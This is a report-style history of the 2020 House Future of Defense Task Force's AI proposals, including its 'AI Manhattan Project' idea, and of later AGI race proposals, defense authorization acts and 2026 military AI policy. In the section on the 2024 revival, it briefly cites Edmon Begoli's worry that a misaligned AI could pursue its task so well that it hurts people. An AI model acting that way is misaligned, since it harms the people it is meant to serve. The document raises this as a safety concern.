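Lofgren calculated the Manhattan Project's cost in current money, which the task force had not done. The project cost about $2 billion between 1942 and 1945, which he converted to perhaps $5 billion a year. He wrote that some Pentagon officials were planning to recommend an AI fund of about $200 million. They had wanted more but thought $1 billion or above was politically impossible, "even though Congress itself used the term Manhattan Project".

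Lofgren's conversion is somewhat low. Consumer prices in 2020 were roughly 15 times those of the war years, so the project's $2 billion becomes about $30 billion, or $7.5 billion a year over four years. As a share of the economy, the gap is far larger. The project took about a quarter of one percent of wartime output, which in 2020 would have been around $50 billion a year. The $200 million in the comparison was for one proposed fund, not for everything the Pentagon spent on AI. But even $1 billion, Shah's ceiling for the Pentagon's yearly AI research, is a fifth of Lofgren's estimate, which supports his conclusion that nobody was preparing to spend money on the scale Moulton had described.

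Lofgren also objected that the Manhattan Project had basically one technical objective, even though its scientists tried several routes to it. He argued that AI in 2020 was narrow and that each application might need its own data, training and algorithms, so it was hard to say what an AI project's single objective would be. He suggested that an AI Manhattan Project could pay for systems designed around AI from the start, rather than help existing programs "sprinkle" AI on top.

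Moulton told Clark that the analogy was about uniting universities, industry and government behind a practical goal, which would partly meet this objection. The rule on AI alternatives might also lead to some systems of the kind Lofgren wanted. But requiring new programs to be "AI-ready" comes close to the sprinkling he warned against, and the task force never named a single thing for its project to build.

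### The idea returns in 2024 and 2025

By 2024, a single general-purpose model could do many tasks that had needed separate systems in 2020. In November of that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on relations with China, made pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) its top recommendation. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the commission wanted Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI, which the commission defined as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains.

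The 2020 task force wanted to spread AI through the military by changing how the Pentagon buys weapons. The commission wanted the government to pursue a single capability by giving long-term contracts to AI, cloud computing and data center companies, and by directing the Secretary of Defense to make the effort a national priority. That plan is closer to the original Manhattan Project, although private companies would do much of the work. The Washington Times did not report a cost for the program or an accompanying treaty.

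Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage", much as the task force had warned in 2020. If Kuiken is right, China has the same reason to race, and an openly declared American program would strengthen that reason. A race also leaves developers less time to make their systems safe. Edmon Begoli, the founding director of an AI security center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which grew out of the Manhattan Project, had told the newspaper months earlier that he worried about a misaligned AI so good at its task that it hurts people. AGI is also a vaguer goal than a bomb. The scientists of 1945 could see whether their device exploded, but experts could argue for years over whether a system matches people at everything.

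In July 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright echoed the call for a second Manhattan Project and linked it to a revival of nuclear power, according to *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In the paper, Major General Jake Kwon and CSIS researcher Benjamin Jensen favored such a project but described yet another kind. They argued that progress depends more on chips, data, energy and a large network of firms than on secluded laboratories, because developers already know the mathematics and basic designs of AI models.

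Kwon and Jensen therefore gave the Army a supporting role, like its work building and guarding the secret cities of the 1940s. Reserve and National Guard units could help build data centers and power projects, mixed teams of intelligence and cyber specialists could help companies keep out spies, and Army training could supply workers. Much of the construction would be commercial. Kwon and Jensen also wanted the Army's security teams to manage how adversaries perceived the project, to avoid provoking them and speeding up an arms race.

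They came closest to the 2020 report in urging the Army to become the first service to use AI at scale, but they did not mention that report. Kwon and Jensen began their list of calls for a second Manhattan Project with the commission's in November 2024. The Washington Times did not mention the task force either. The later proposals may have arisen independently of it, since the atomic bomb is an obvious comparison for anyone who believes that one technology will decide a contest between great powers.

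## Effect on the defense authorization acts for 2021 and 2022

### The 2021 act

The House passed its version of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 on July 21, 2020, and the Senate passed its own two days later. The task force's report came out on September 29, too late for members to add its recommendations to either bill in committee or on the floor. The only remaining opportunity was the conference, where negotiators from both chambers merge their bills. Negotiators are supposed to settle differences rather than add new subjects, although party leaders can get around that limit. The House approved the merged text on December 8 and the Senate on December 11. President Trump vetoed it on December 23 for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress completed its override on January 1, 2021.

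The task force's members had direct access to the conference through Smith and Thornberry, who led the House side. But the report contained little that was useful in the negotiations. The two bills already had AI provisions on matters such as who should supervise the JAIC's director, a question on which the task force had made no recommendation.

Members could also have used what they learned at the hearings when the committee voted on its bill in early July, but the co-chairs, Moulton and Banks, did not later claim credit for this. When they reviewed their recommendations in a March 2022 implementation report (Future of Defense Task Force, 2022), they cited sections of the 2021 act on cybersecurity, small businesses and research partnerships. They did not cite the act's AI provisions or say that task force members had written any of the sections they cited.

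### The commissions behind the text

Two temporary commissions, which Congress had created in the act for fiscal year 2019, influenced the 2021 act much more than the task force did. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which included sitting members of Congress, published its report on cyber defense in March 2020, in time for that summer's bills. About 25 of its recommendations became law in the 2021 act, including the creation of a National Cyber Director in the White House. One of its members, Jim Langevin, also chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee that handled cyber and AI policy.

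The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) followed the same schedule. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. They and two other commissioners testified before Langevin's subcommittee on September 17, 2020, six days before the task force submitted its report. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) explained that they could not "retreat for a year" before advising Congress. By agreement with both armed services committees, they had issued recommendations every quarter, more than 80 by then.

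The commissioners then reviewed the pending bills section by section. The House bill would make the JAIC's director answer to the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary. It would also create a senior steering committee on emerging technology, but without the intelligence officials the commissioners wanted. Another section would require the Pentagon to check whether it had enough ethical, legal and technical expertise to buy and use AI responsibly. Others would train recruiters in AI, let new employees start unclassified work while they waited for security clearances, and test whether agencies could judge programmers by samples of their work. The Senate bill included a version of the commission's proposal to test recruits for computational thinking.

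Much of this remained in the bill after conference. The final act moved the JAIC under the deputy secretary and created the steering committee. It also set up a group to plan a national AI research resource, which would give university researchers computing power and data that mostly large companies could afford.

Some of the measures the NSCAI praised originated in Congress. Members of the House Science Committee introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, in March 2020. Other members wrote the CHIPS for America Act, which authorized subsidies for chip factories. Both became part of the 2021 act with the commission's support, but Congress did not fund the subsidies until 2022. Two of the commission's boldest ideas failed: an academy to train technologists for the civil service, and a reserve corps of civilian experts who would work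 for the government 38 days a year.

### How the task force and the NSCAI differed

The task force had six months to examine all of defense, and it relied on the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The NSCAI had 15 commissioners, its own staff and more than two years to study only AI.

The task force and the commissioners both thought the United States was in a contest it had to win. Schmidt and colleagues asked for "a fully funded and fully supported strategy to win the AI competition", and they too blamed bureaucratic and cultural obstacles for the slow adoption of AI. But while the task force wanted to make every major weapons program consider AI, the commissioners wanted to change who was in charge, whom the government hired and who had access to computing power. The commissioners' proposals were easier to pass because a new committee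 or reporting line does not threaten any particular weapon, whereas a compulsory comparison with an autonomous alternative could give a program's opponents a reason to cancel it.

The NSCAI was also more specific than the task force about money. In its final report of March 2021, it asked for $8 billion a year for the Pentagon's AI research by 2025 and $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026. The Pentagon's share alone was more than the $5 billion a year that Lofgren had estimated for the Manhattan Project. The commission set the same target as the task force for the Pentagon's science and technology account, 3.4 percent of the defense budget.

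The task force and the commissioners differed most on a treaty. In September 2020 the commissioners wanted "an international consensus" against harmful uses of AI, such as disinformation and authoritarian control, but did not propose a treaty. In their final report they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, because they saw no reliable way to verify one and doubted that Russia and China would comply. They wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. The task force had taken no position on a ban on autonomous weapons, so the two views were compatible, but most limits on military software are also hard to verify.

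### The 2022 act

President Biden signed the act for fiscal year 2022 on December 27, 2021. The House committee did not vote on its version until September, so the task force had almost a year to influence it. Six of the task force's eight members were still on the committee. In the implementation report, the co-chairs cited more than a dozen of the act's sections as progress.

Section 146 requires the Pentagon to review whether its major weapons can meet future threats and to brief Congress on the results, and the Government Accountability Office checks the work. Moulton and Banks claimed a direct role in this provision, writing that members had "successfully commissioned" the review. *Moulton and Banks Release Future of Defense Task Force Implementation Report* (2022), from the Office of Congressman Seth Moulton, repeated the claim. It is plausible, since the section resembles their proposal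 and they were in a position to push for it.

However, the review is weaker than the two outside studies the task force had proposed, because section 146 has the Pentagon assess its own weapons.

Several sections address problems that witnesses described at the hearings. Section 834 created a pilot program to speed up the purchase of innovative technology, and it comes closer than anything else in the act to bridging the valley of death. In the program's first year, the Pentagon divided $100 million among ten projects. The average award of $10 million was at the low end of what the small drone maker Flournoy described had needed. Section 871 set up another pilot program to test different ways of buying equipment for urgent missions that involve more than one service.

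Section 1004 established a commission to study how the Pentagon plans and spends its budget. Its 14 members eventually included Susan Davis, who had retired from Congress, and two of the task force's witnesses, Eric Fanning and Raj Shah. People from the task force thus kept working on defense budgeting after its mandate ended. This does not prove that the task force inspired the commission, because many people in Washington had wanted to reform the budget process for years.

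The remaining sections are harder to connect to the task force. Section 909 requires the Pentagon to appoint an officer to recruit digital experts, but hiring such people was also one of the NSCAI's main themes. Section 1091 created a national security commission on biotechnology. The co-chairs listed it as a notable achievement, although creating one was not among their 55 recommendations. They named no sponsors, amendments or votes for any of these sections. The evidence shows that Congress moved in the direction the task force wanted, and that task force members claimed a part in the change made by section 146.

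### How the co-chairs graded the results

Moulton and Banks graded all 55 recommendations themselves, on a five-step scale inspired by the Solarium Commission's. They counted 14 as fully or nearly fully implemented, 34 as partly implemented or started, and 7 as not implemented. Only five received the top grade. None of the four AI recommendations was among the 14, as the grades from the Future of Defense Task Force show:

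| Recommendation | Grade, March 2022 | Evidence the co-chairs gave |
|---|---|---|
| Major weapons programs must evaluate an AI or autonomous alternative | Starting | Section 246 of the 2022 act, which requires a report on autonomy in major weapons |
| New major programs must be "AI-ready" and fit the joint network | None | No proposal in Congress to require it |
| The Pentagon gets wider authority to evaluate mature technology | Partial | Section 836, which requires the Pentagon to recruit software experts for purchasing |
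| The United States leads the creation of a global AI treaty | Starting | Pentagon ethics principles, European Union rules and a UNESCO resolution |

The treaty grade is too generous. The task force recommended that the United States lead in making a treaty, and none of the three items the co-chairs cited is evidence that it had begun. The Pentagon adopted the first, its ethics principles, in February 2020, seven months before the task force recommended a treaty. For the second, the co-chairs wrote that the European Union had created "binding regulations" on AI, but they cited a proposal that the EU did not adopt until 2024. The third was a non-binding resolution on AI ethics at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The co-chairs noted that 193 countries had signed it, but the United States was not among them. It had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not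 return until 2023.

The grades for the purchasing measures are also doubtful. Section 246 gives Congress information about autonomy, but a program manager can still ignore AI and receive funding. Section 836 may help the Pentagon judge software, but it gives no new authority to evaluate mature technology. The co-chairs acknowledged this weakness and wrote that slow purchasing rules still held the Pentagon back. Banks had thought the rule on AI alternatives might matter most, but by March 2022 Congress had only ordered a report.

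Similar problems affect the grades outside AI. The co-chairs rated the recommendation on Middle Eastern allies as nearly complete and cited the Abraham Accords, which Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain had signed eight days before the task force submitted its report. They also gave a near-full grade for policy on the Americas and the Arctic, based in part on strategies that the Pentagon and the Air Force had published before September 2020. Four of the 14 highest grades concern relations with other countries, which depend far more on presidents and foreign governments than on a House panel.

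The list of 55 items also leaves out some of the most demanding proposals. The 2020 report called for a panel to choose which weapons to retire, but the implementation report did not grade that panel separately. The only graded item on legacy platforms was the study, which counted as nearly complete. The implementation report also did not grade the target of spending one percent of gross domestic product on research, or the AI Manhattan Project as a whole.

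The results were mixed where the co-chairs gave figures. The Pentagon's science and technology account rose from 2.1 percent of its budget in fiscal year 2021 to 2.23 percent in 2022. At that pace, reaching 3.4 percent would have taken another nine years. The task force had also wanted ten times as much money for the Defense Innovation Unit and similar organizations. Congress authorized $31.8 million for the unit in 2022, up from $29.3 million two years earlier, while the Air Force's AFWERX program lost more than a quarter of its budget. The co-chairs graded this as partial implementation. Appropriators later gave the unit nearly $1 billion in fiscal year 2024.

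Moulton and Banks gave a nearly full score for the target that each service spend one percent of its budget on integrating new technology. They based the score on the services' budget requests for all research and development, which had exceeded one percent long before the task force existed.

The co-chairs wrote that the fight over legacy platforms was "just beginning" and that national service had seen the least progress. Their scale is a poor measure of the task force's influence because it records whether a recommended action happened, not who caused it.

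### The AI recommendations in 2026

In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department since 2025, announced a strategy for "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the change AI is bringing to the military "is a race" and ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

President Trump followed on June 5 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), promising a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. It gives national security agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. This resembles the task force's idea that the Pentagon should make more use of mature technology, but it concerns models that companies already sell, not the design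 of new ships or vehicles. The memorandum does not require major weapons programs to evaluate an AI alternative or to be AI-ready. It also directs the Energy Department to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, a research program that Trump compared to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in 2025.

Congress has taken more interest in what military AI should be allowed to do. The act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. For fiscal year 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved detailed rules for autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules would write into law the Pentagon's existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the task force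 had criticized in 2020 as open to broad interpretation. To meet the standard, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

These rules would rely on the Pentagon's testing office to ensure that the weapons work reliably against an adversary that adapts, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies.

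Two former members of the task force, Banks and Slotkin, now sit on the Senate committee. Slotkin introduced a separate bill on military AI, but according to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text mostly follows one by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. In *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House and Senate bills in mid-October. The full House had passed its version by then, but only the committee's text was available from the Senate.

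NSPM-11 could change the policy that the Senate committee wants to make law, because it ordered Hegseth to revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. A statute would limit how far Hegseth or a later secretary could loosen the requirements. The memorandum also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the new memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

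The global treaty has made the least progress of the AI proposals, although governments have reached narrower agreements. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries endorsed it, but it is not binding and China did not join. In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Most of the governments that drafted it were democracies, as the task force wanted, but it does not cover national defense. The Biden administration left office without ratifying it. In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The NSCAI had recommended seeking that promise.

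The Trump administration has since turned against global rules for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The same month Michael Waltz, who had signed the task force's call for a treaty, became the US ambassador to the UN. NSPM-11 contains no treaty proposal, and its only task for the State Department is to produce a strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, by contrast, has repeatedly called for international governance of AI.
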